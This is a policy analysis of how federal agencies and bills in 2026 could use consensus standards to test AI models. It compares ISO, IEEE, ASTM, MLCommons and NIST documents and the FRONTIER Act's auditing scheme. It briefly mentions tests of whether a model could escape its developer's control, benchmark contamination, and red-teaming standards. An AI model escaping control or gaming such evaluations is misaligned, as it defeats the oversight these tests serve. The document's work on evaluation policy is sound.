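An agency can move to a new edition of a standard in its contracts without rulemaking. It can name the new edition in its next contract or agree with the contractor to amend the current one. Without an amendment, a two-year contract could lag the latest edition by two years.

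### Which features could an AI agency copy?

The table compares these routes with incorporation by reference.

| Route | Legal force of the standard | Test of the process behind it | Time to admit a new edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Binding | None at the Federal Register stage; the NTTAA preference applies when the agency chooses | Often years, because the agency must amend its rule |
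| FDA recognition | Optional, but a false declaration is illegal | The Circular's five attributes, apparently applied flexibly | 60 days from a request; 3 to 6 months in two recent cases |
| FAA accepted means | Optional, but the manufacturer must use some accepted method | None in part 23; FAA reviews the method itself | Roughly 2 to 23 months |
| Consumer product reliance | Voluntary, with a duty to report products that fall short | None; the commission asks if it cuts risk and if companies will follow it | No formal step |
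| Toy standard | Binding | None for each revision, since Congress chose ASTM; the commission can object on safety | 180 days, unless the commission objects |
| Health software | The newer version is optional and the older one remains the minimum | None specific to newer versions | About a year |
| Purchasing | Binding on the supplier by contract | The NTTAA preference | Next contract or amendment |

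An agency could copy several features on its own authority. If it already has a safety requirement, it could publish a list of the tests it accepts as evidence, decide on requests within 60 days, accept part of a test and explain each decision. Copying the FAA model would require a new rule, but an agency with the power to set safety requirements could generally write them as goals. It could also let developers use newer approved versions of a standard, as the health department did, provided they could still choose the edition in the regulation.

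Other features depend on Congress. FDA's penalties for false declarations come from its statute. Without such a law, an AI agency might still be able to act against a company that lied, for example under general laws on fraud or false statements, but it couldn't call the model "adulterated" and treat it as unlawful to sell. The toy procedure depends even more on legislation, because under the fixed-edition rule an agency can't declare that future editions will bind companies unless the agency objects.

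The largest obstacle to copying FDA or FAA is that both agencies approve products before they go on sale. Recognition saves manufacturers work because they already have to prove something to the government. No federal agency has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release, so a developer would gain little from declaring that its chatbot had passed the chemical-weapons test. AI in a medical device is an exception. FDA could recognise a test for it under its current powers, and a manufacturer could use that test in its next application.

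## What do federal AI orders and bills say about standards?

As of December 2026, no binding federal rule appears to incorporate a consensus standard written specifically for AI. However, the Code of Federal Regulations cites thousands of private standards, and a rule on a narrow type of product could cite one about AI that has gone unnoticed. FDA recognises two AI documents, but device makers don't have to use them.

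A binding rule for the most capable models would probably have to come from Congress. Members wrote several bills in 2026, and the main ones would require outside experts to check AI companies but don't settle which standard the experts should use. The President chose voluntary arrangements instead, with an executive order in June and an accord with AI companies in September.

### The June 2026 executive order

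President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Section 3 requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' advanced cyber abilities, which could help people break into computer systems. A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing models. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models meet it.

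The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in a legal summary for clients, give the deadline as 1 August. Under the framework, a developer should be able to ask the government whether an unreleased model is covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners.

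A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to the officials the agencies must consult, so NIST only advises on these tests.

The order doesn't require a consensus process or public comment for the benchmarks or the framework. The benchmarks are classified, so they would fail the openness requirement anyway, because security researchers without a clearance can't read them or propose changes. An agency also couldn't incorporate them by reference while they stay classified.

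There are good reasons for the secrecy. Developers could train on published tasks, and realistic hacking tasks might help hackers. If a consensus test of cyber abilities existed, the agencies could plausibly call it impractical for those reasons. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible, and developers see only the assessments the government decides to share.

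The framework is voluntary for developers, and Section 3(c) prevents officials from reading the section as authority to require licensing or preclearance of new models. Companies would presumably join to learn about problems early or to stay on good terms with a large customer.

### The Great American AI Act

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They wanted comments from stakeholders, experts and the public before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

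Most of the draft's safety duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected this definition to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

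Each of these companies would have to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon. The company would also have to explain how its plan incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-recognized best practices", but it could choose which ones. For example, a company might cite ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, and write its own chemical-weapons test.

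The Commerce Department could go further by writing regulations on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for catastrophic risk. It would have to invite public comment and consult academics, open-source developers, companies and public bodies. These regulations could make a consensus test binding. But the draft doesn't require the department to write them, and its power to do so would expire after three years. Unless Congress renewed that power, it would probably expire before the department's first scheduled review of any test it had adopted.

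### What would CAISI do?

The draft would also write CAISI into statute, making it harder for a later administration to close or reshape the centre. CAISI would get up to $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and could pay technical experts more than ordinary federal salaries. Like the rulemaking power, this part would expire after three years.

CAISI would work with NIST's laboratories and, where appropriate, the military and intelligence agencies on "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards" for AI security. The wording leaves out "consensus", so a test that CAISI wrote with intelligence officials could fit the description without getting the preference that the NTTAA gives voluntary consensus standards.

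Other duties would fit the existing standards system better. CAISI would catalogue the evaluation methods that companies and academics already use, and check whether they work. It would also help agencies and companies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, which standards bodies could then draw on. CAISI would supply evidence and drafts, and a private committee would vote on the standard.

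Information that companies gave CAISI for this work would be exempt from disclosure, however, and CAISI could publish it only with the company's consent. A committee setting a pass mark for the chemical-weapons test would want to know how current models perform on it, and CAISI might have those results but be unable to share them. Without the confidentiality rule, companies would probably volunteer less, because competitors could read what they handed over.

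CAISI would also license independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would check AI companies, so it would both decide which verifiers qualify and supply some of the methods they might use.

The draft's sections on CAISI's role and the developers' frameworks don't mention voluntary consensus standards, the NTTAA or Circular A-119. Its sponsors use the language of consensus standards elsewhere. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a "voluntary consensus effort" for data about AI and jobs. Section 411 would have federal officials form coalitions with friendly governments to promote standards led by the private sector, on principles compatible with World Trade Organization rules.

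### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill, which doesn't mention CAISI, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the rules and license the verifiers.

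The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, and would review them at least once a year. The public could comment on these regulations. The bill then sets up two kinds of outside check, depending on the company's size:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered, by totals over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
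| Who does the checking | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | A licensed IVO |
| Question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Is the framework good enough, and does the company manage its risks well? |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |

An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposed to use and explaining how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on these decisions. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if changes in technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

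So each verifier would write or choose its own tests, and the bill doesn't require a consensus process for them. The public has a right to comment on the Under Secretary's regulations but not on an applicant's plan. A toxicologist who could tell that a verifier's chemical-weapons questions were too easy might not learn of them until the assessment report was published. The report has to describe the methods, but the company can redact parts of it.

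After each assessment, the company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding to any recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that response was adequate. The company would send both the main findings and this opinion to the Under Secretary.

A company that failed to hire a verifier, gave it too little access or didn't file its reports could face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The bill doesn't set a fine for having a framework that the verifier considers inadequate. Commerce would have to specify in its regulations when corrective action was mandatory.

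The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

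Standards could also affect final orders. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing the risk in question, the Secretary would have to apply them before making the formal finding that supports a final order. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have some reason not to.

### A company's own plan or an outside standard?

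The compliance audit checks whether a company kept its own promises, so the result depends on how much the company promised. Suppose Company A's framework calls for 50 attempts to get the model's help with a chemical weapon, and allows a release if no more than five answers are usable. It runs the 50 attempts, gets five usable answers and releases the model. Company B promises to release its model only if 2,995 attempts produce no usable answers. It runs out of time after 2,500 attempts, none of which produced a usable answer, and releases the model anyway.

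The auditor would report that Company A followed its framework and Company B did not. Yet Company A's model gave usable help 10 per cent of the time, while Company B can be 95 per cent confident that its model's rate of usable help is below about 0.12 per cent. The audit would make the more careful company look worse, and might lead it to promise less next year.

A company that writes its own plan can still change it as soon as it learns of a new danger, and it knows its own models better than any committee does. An audit would also catch a company that had quietly stopped doing its tests. But under the FRONTIER Act, a company could weaken its plan first and publish its justification up to 30 days later. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could prevent this if they included numbers, such as a minimum of 1,000 attempts.

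Independent verification would partly solve the problem, because a verifier could call Company A's plan inadequate. It would judge the plan by whether the company achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This criterion is so loose that two verifiers could run the same chemical-weapons test and still disagree about whether the benefits of a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people justify a small chance of disaster.

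An outside standard would give both companies the same test. If it required 2,995 attempts without a usable answer, Company A would fail and Company B would have to run another 495. A buyer or regulator could then compare their results. But verifiers using their own methods could adapt sooner when a test became outdated.

Commerce could combine the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a common consensus test that every verifier must run alongside any other tests it chooses. This seems better than either approach alone, provided a good common test exists.

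### What does the silence about consensus standards mean?

The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the NTTAA, Circular A-119 or voluntary consensus standards. This omission wouldn't repeal the NTTAA, so Commerce would still have to follow it when writing a technical test into its minimum requirements.

The NTTAA doesn't bind private verifiers, however. An IVO could use one AI laboratory's protocol instead of a consensus test of the same thing, without having to explain why. Critics might argue that Commerce "uses" the protocol when it approves the verifier's plan, since OMB's definition of use extends beyond regulations to other agency activities. Commerce could answer that it had only judged whether the plan was adequate. It is unclear which argument would prevail, because the NTTAA was written for agencies that choose standards themselves. Handing such decisions to private verifiers also raises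 constitutional questions.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have removed the word "standards" deliberately. The June draft referred to national and international standards, but the Act refers to "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The June draft also required assessments to take account of "relevant standards and best practices", and the July version replaced "standards" with "approaches" and added "frameworks" and "methods".

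The sponsors may have thought that too few AI standards existed to base a law on. Or the reason may have been committee politics, since the House Science Committee oversees NIST and the sponsors wanted the safety bill in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The House referred it to both. The new wording gives a consensus standard no advantage over a widely accepted company protocol or NIST guide.

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk, including certification requirements. A state therefore couldn't require developers to prove that they meet a consensus standard on such risks, although it could still set conditions for the AI that its own government buys.

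Congress could settle most of this with a short amendment that tells the Under Secretary to prefer consensus standards for any test that all verifiers must run, and tells verifiers to publish their reasons when they use something else for the same purpose. This would add little work for verifiers, since they would already have to describe their methods in their reports.

### Other proposals in Congress

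*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the SAFE AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in July. The act would create a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models. Whether the tests would be consensus standards would depend on how NIST ran the process. NIST could let outsiders vote, as its Information Technology Laboratory does under ANSI's rules, or write the tests itself after taking comments.

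Senator Maria Cantwell's framework focuses on prompt reporting of serious incidents, such as a company losing control of an AI agent. Companies could report incidents without meeting any technical standard, but a consensus vocabulary could make their reports easier for officials to compare.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to protect the public. It would also ban the release of "superintelligence", which the bill defines partly by abilities such as breaking into secured systems. Even this ban would depend on standards, because enforcing it would require a test for those abilities.

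In the House, Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act addresses standards most directly. It would have NIST develop and maintain standards for organisations that use AI agents, including several layers of security. As with Warner's proposal, the status of these standards would depend on the process NIST used.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

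The external auditor would have the same difficulty as an auditor under the FRONTIER Act, because it would need a standard to compare a company's controls against. The company's own policies would be the easiest choice, but using them would reward companies for promising little. The six companies could instead agree to use ISO/IEC 42001, which auditors can already check companies against, although it covers a company's management rather than its models' test results. As long as the Accord remains a private promise, the NTTAA does not affect which standard the companies pick.

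### Objections and replies

Public argument over the June draft was mostly about whether it should override state laws. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO trade union federation criticised the proposed override, according to Hendrix, while two technology industry groups supported the draft. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

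Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft's safety rules did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Third-party auditing itself has wide support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that large AI developers and safety advocates already backed it. Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of IVOs, welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Fathom takes no money from AI laboratories, but it has an interest in seeing its own model become law. It is also easy to agree on auditing when nobody has settled what the auditors will test.

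One serious worry about verification is that a company would choose its own IVO, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to pick a verifier that asked 50 easy questions over one that asked 3,000 hard ones. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must find each plan adequate, check the verifier's funding and conflicts of interest, and revoke its licence if the models it verified turn out to be insufficiently safe. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence. These safeguards could work, but they depend on officials noticing when a verifier is too lenient, which would be much easier if all verifiers ran at least one test in common.

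Verifiers would also have broad legal immunity. If a model that a verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Supporters could argue that nobody would take the job without this protection, since a single catastrophe might cost billions and one mistake could bankrupt a verifier. A verifier could still lose its licence, but only after the harm had occurred. Immunity would be easier to defend if verifiers had to follow a recognised standard to get it, because a court could then check whether they had.

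### Where the measures stand after the midterm elections

The June order didn't need Congress, so the elections didn't change it. The President can change or withdraw it at any time. The Accord also depends on him and on the six companies.

The Great American AI Act has been split into separate bills. Saxena reported on 17 September that eleven bills carrying most of the package had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte said they could be combined into one bill for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act was before the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped it would get a hearing in November. By 18 November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

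*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that the elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If the current Congress doesn't pass the AI bills, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal law, so a state could probably require developers to meet a tougher consensus standard. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Auditors would have few established methods for this, so who writes the tests would matter even more.

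Any bill Democrats pass will still need the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, and they don't have that many seats in either.

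## Which AI evaluation and safety standards would qualify today?

Several AI standards would probably qualify for the federal preference. Most define terms, describe how a company should manage its AI systems, or give general advice on testing. An agency could not use any of them to determine whether a model can break into a computer network, escape its developer's control, or help somebody make a chemical weapon. The documents that address those dangers come mostly from AI companies, research groups and government bodies, and no consensus body appears to have approved any of them.

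### How ISO and IEC standards get American approval

Much of the consensus work on AI takes place in SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. It first met in April 2018, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. The retailer iTeh Standards listed 45 published SC 42 standards in its catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* in April 2026.

Countries vote on these standards through their national standards bodies. A draft International Standard needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026). A committee at INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, sets the US position on AI standards, according to INCITS's *Groups*. A toxicologist who wanted to change an ISO draft would therefore join the INCITS committee, try to persuade it, and hope that the US delegation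 could persuade other countries.

INCITS's *Organization, Policies and Procedures* (2021) lets any "directly and materially affected" organisation vote on a technical committee if it pays the fee, attends meetings and returns ballots. Only US parties may vote on US positions. An organisation that can't afford the fee can ask for a waiver. The president of the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association that runs INCITS, decides these requests in confidence. In April 2024 the AI committee's members included Microsoft, Nvidia, the FDA and a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

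INCITS's technical committees only advise, and its Executive Board is the consensus body for American National Standards. The board follows ANSI's balance rule, but three of its interest categories are for producers: hardware companies, software companies, and companies that make both. On a hypothetical board of 30, each of these categories could hold 10 seats, so producers would hold every seat without any category exceeding the one-third limit for safety standards. ANSI's ban on domination would be enforced only if an affected party complained.

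INCITS does better on due process and appeals. Members get four weeks' notice of in-person meetings and two weeks' notice of online ones. Anyone who votes against a standard must give reasons. The board then holds a meeting to resolve the objections, and if any remain, members see them before confirming or changing their votes. An appellant has 15 days to challenge a procedural decision. The appellant and the secretariat each choose one member of a three-person panel and agree on the third.

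The public can normally read a draft only during its comment period. A committee can open more of its files by a two-thirds vote, but not its drafts. OMB's definition of openness probably allows these limits, since OMB dropped the requirement for participation "at all stages". INCITS's *Organization, Policies and Procedures* (2022) revised the sections on approval and appeals, so some of these details may have changed.

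INCITS normally adopts every ISO or IEC standard in its field, word for word, as an American National Standard. It uses this route only if the US voted for the international text. The committee usually has 90 days to argue against adoption. The public can also comment, but comments can't change the text at this stage. INCITS forwards technical comments to the committee for use in future US positions.

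The domestic review therefore adds little evidence that an ISO standard is a consensus standard. The stronger evidence is ISO's own process, which includes national votes, comments on drafts and appeals by member bodies. FDA already lists ISO among the bodies whose process usually has the five attributes. Balance is harder to judge because ISO counts final votes by country. To find out whether AI companies had dominated the drafting, an agency would have to look at who attended the working group and who sat on the national committees.

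### ISO/IEC 42001 and the standards around it

Among AI safety documents, ISO/IEC 42001 is the strongest candidate for a voluntary consensus standard that a company can be audited against. ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) describes the US edition as an identical adoption that applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. The US edition dates from 29 July 2024, about seven months after ISO published the original.

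ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a management process. Suppose a chatbot developer lists chemical weapons as a risk, puts an employee in charge of it, tries 50 times to get the model to help make them, and reviews the results every year. An auditor might think 50 attempts were too few, but the standard contains no minimum number that the company must meet.

Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify companies against 42001. An agency could accept a certificate as evidence of orderly management, but not as evidence that a model was safe.

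ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, has much the same claim to being a consensus standard and is less controversial. An agency could use the standard's definition of "AI system" in almost any AI rule, but it would need to define newer terms such as "frontier model" using another source.

### SC 42's work on testing

SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Part 2, published in November 2025, is the most general of the parts discussed here. ISO (2025) says it explains how to apply an existing set of software-testing standards to AI and how to choose test techniques based on a system's risks. It costs 159 Swiss francs. An engineer could use it to plan a testing programme but would still have to find or write the chemical-weapons questions.

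Part 2 is a "technical specification", which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when there isn't yet enough support for a full International Standard. It needs approval from two-thirds of the committee members' votes, instead of the 75 per cent that a draft International Standard needs. The ISO draft shows an eight-week ballot, from 9 June to 4 August 2025. ANSI's example also uses two-thirds, so Part 2 would probably still count as a consensus standard. But an agency deciding how much confidence to place in it would have reason to consider the lower threshold.

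Two other parts are closer to what a regulator of chatbots would want. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It will give "technology-agnostic guidance" on planning and carrying out the attacks, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. Work began in April 2025, and the German institute DIN's page, also titled *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026.

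Part 8 deals with systems that answer written prompts with text, such as chatbots. It covers quality, which SC 42 defines to include safety, and will contain both requirements and guidance, according to the British Standards Institution's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, according to ISO. Neither part can qualify yet because a draft does not yet reflect consensus. Judging by their published scopes, both will explain how to run and interpret tests without setting a pass mark.

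SC 42 is also developing a measurement standard, ISO/IEC 4213, which covers how to measure the performance of AI that sorts, predicts, groups or recommends things. ISO lists a new edition as a draft International Standard. It doesn't cover text generation, but it could apply to the separate filters that many chatbots use to sort dangerous prompts from harmless ones. If a filter catches 950 of 1,000 dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 harmless ones, it catches 95 per cent of the dangerous prompts, and about 83 per cent of the prompts it flags are dangerous. A standard way of calculating these figures would let an agency compare two companies' filters, provided both companies tested them on the same prompts.

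### IEEE and ASTM

IEEE and ASTM both have procedures that fit the Circular well. Each lets individuals take part, keeps producers from outvoting everyone else, answers objections and hears appeals. Both set a higher bar for approval than ANSI's example does. The table applies each body's voting rule to the same ballot, with 30 members, 24 ballots returned and 3 abstentions:

| Rule | What it requires | Approvals needed |
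|---|---|---|
| ANSI's example | Two-thirds of the votes for or against | 14 |
| INCITS's two-thirds rule (2021) | Two-thirds of those votes and a majority of all members | 16 |
| IEEE | 75 per cent of those votes | 16 |
| ASTM, main committee | 90 per cent of those votes | 19 |

INCITS's rule also prevents four people from approving a standard for a body of 30, since at least 16 must approve it.

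IEEE's best-known AI standards are the 7000 series. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. IEEE 7003, from 2024, covers how developers should look for and reduce bias. IEEE 7001 comes closer to setting thresholds, because it defines assessable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. An agency could require a particular level, which would help an investigator find out why a robot hit someone but wouldn't measure how dangerous a chatbot is.

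ASTM's relevant standards are mostly about physical machines. ASTM F3269 describes how to limit the behaviour of an aircraft function that is too complex to verify fully. A monitor hands control to a simpler backup if the function goes outside safe limits. ASTM also has test methods for how well driverless industrial vehicles navigate. These standards show that a consensus body can write tests and safeguards for autonomous systems, at least when people agree on what counts as failure. An aircraft that leaves its permitted area has clearly failed, but experts might disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on chemistry was usable.

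### AILuminate

AILuminate is the candidate closest to a finished safety test for chatbots. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released version 1.0 in December 2024. The test sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, including weapons capable of mass harm, and AI models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's published rules. Developers can practise on sample prompts, but MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret.

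AILuminate also sets thresholds for its five grades, which range from "Poor" to "Excellent". The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a chatbot's answers break the rules, and the other grades depend on how the chatbot compares with reference models.

This rate equals the hypothetical limit of one usable answer in a thousand, but AILuminate counts answers that break its rules, whether or not they are usable. An answer that encourages a poisoner but contains no useful chemistry would break the rules, while a correct answer to an innocent-looking question about a reaction might not, even if it supplied the one step a poisoner was missing. Testing single prompts also doesn't show what a determined person could get from a chatbot over a week of conversation.

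An overall grade can also hide failures concentrated in one category. Suppose the official test had 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories and a chatbot gave 11 bad answers. Its overall rate would be about 0.09 per cent, low enough for "Excellent". But if all 11 were about weapons, the rate for that category would be 1.1 per cent. MLCommons also grades each category, so an agency that used the benchmark should look at the weapons grade rather than the overall one.

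AILuminate is less certain to qualify than any ISO standard. MLCommons has invited outsiders into the working group behind it, which helps meet the openness requirement. But the benchmark's public documentation doesn't make clear whether the group was balanced, whether it formally voted on version 1.0, or whether objectors could appeal. MLCommons could settle much of this by publishing a record of how it approved the benchmark. Until then, an agency should probably treat AILuminate as a private standard.

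### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often by using other software. In June 2025, Google gave Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies communicate, to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation.

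Both protocols specify formats for exchanging messages. They include some security features, such as ways for an agent to prove that it is authorized to use a tool, but neither includes tests of whether the agent behaves safely once it has access.

These projects are arguably more open than traditional standards bodies. Anyone can read the specification, see most of the discussion and propose a change without paying a fee. They do much worse on balance and consensus. Maintainers decide which proposals to accept, and when Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol, the protocol's lead maintainers could veto changes. Its rules had no interest categories and did not prevent one company's employees from making the decisions. Agent2Agent has a steering committee of company representatives, which spreads control but leaves out most users.

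The Linux Foundation has solved this problem before by submitting SPDX, its format for listing the components of a piece of software, to ISO and IEC, whose national members approved it as ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. If the agent protocols took the same route, the NTTAA preference would cover the approved version. Later versions would need their own approval.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the laboratories' frameworks

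The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes technical reports and shorter briefs on how frontier developers assess dangerous abilities, set thresholds, reduce risks and work with outside assessors. Its papers on biological risk classify possible tests, for example by whether they measure a model's knowledge or how much the model helps a person in a laboratory.

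These reports mostly describe and compare practices. They list what a company should consider when choosing a threshold but leave the choice to the company. Some would be useful source material for a standards committee, because their writers have run the tests and seen what goes wrong.

But the Forum fails the openness requirement because only companies that build frontier models can join. Outside experts may advise on a report but cannot vote or appeal. The reports would be hard to enforce even as private standards, because they are worded vaguely to suit six companies with different methods.

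The laboratories' own frameworks set thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use similar ideas under different names. These thresholds are qualitative, and each company decides which tests to run and whether the results meet a threshold.

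Each framework is written by a single company, which can change it whenever it wants, so none comes close to meeting the five attributes. A framework that sets out repeatable procedures is at most a company standard.

### Why NIST's documents don't qualify

NIST's AI documents have probably influenced American companies more than any consensus standard except ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Risk Management Framework describes a four-part management process: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers many of the same topics as 42001, but NIST decided the final text.

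CAISI's two best-known drafts are more specific. AI 800-1 covers how to prevent misuse of powerful models, and its second draft, from January 2025, added appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. It combines a management process with testing advice, describing how a developer should anticipate threats, measure a model's abilities and decide on safeguards before release, but companies set their own limits.

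CAISI released the initial draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. It is for technical staff who run evaluations, and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Its advice includes writing down what the evaluation is meant to measure, reporting uncertainty alongside scores, and being careful about giving a model internet access, because it might look up the answers, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026).

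Following that advice would improve almost any AI test, including the chemical-weapons one. A company that got no usable answers in 50 attempts would have to report that the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. But AI 800-2 does not include a test or a pass mark. CAISI also thinks that benchmarks suit structured tasks with checkable answers, and are less useful where people interact with the model or where judgement is subjective. Much of the work of finding dangerous abilities involves such interaction or subjective judgement.

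NIST took public comments on AI 800-2 for 60 days. People could email comments in any form without paying a fee or joining a committee. In one respect this was more open than INCITS, whose members pay to vote. Supporters of NIST could reasonably ask why a committee that charges its members should get a legal preference that a free public consultation doesn't.

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations would not qualify because of how NIST handles comments. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which civil rights and civil society groups sent to NIST on 31 March 2026, praised the work and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it. NIST said that it didn't plan to publish the feedback, so the groups couldn't count on reading what AI companies had written. Due process under the Circular would require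 that access. NIST also offered no vote, formal appeal or promise of a reasoned reply, and it had no consensus body whose membership could be balanced. CAISI could reject every suggestion and still publish the final document.

The same would be true if CAISI accepted all the suggestions, because consensus under the Circular requires a process in which others could overrule CAISI, however good the final text is. CAISI could still submit AI 800-2 to a consensus body, as NIST intends to do with its "zero drafts".

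CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began on 17 February 2026, is a programme of work, so there is nothing yet to test against the five attributes. Under it, NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization", according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST also studies how agents can prove their identity, and the National Science Foundation funds work on open-source protocols. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported two early requests for comment, one on security threats and one on agents' identity and authorisation. Standards bodies could use the results, but having "standards" in the initiative's name gives them no legal status.

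NIST also tests models itself. In July 2026, Defense One (2026) described NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that gives models unseen data and scores them all the same way. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Hidden data would also suit tests of dangerous abilities. But the programme is a service NIST runs, so a company doesn't meet a consensus standard by taking part.

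### The candidates compared

Only the first four rows of the table contain documents that an agency could comfortably treat as voluntary consensus standards now.

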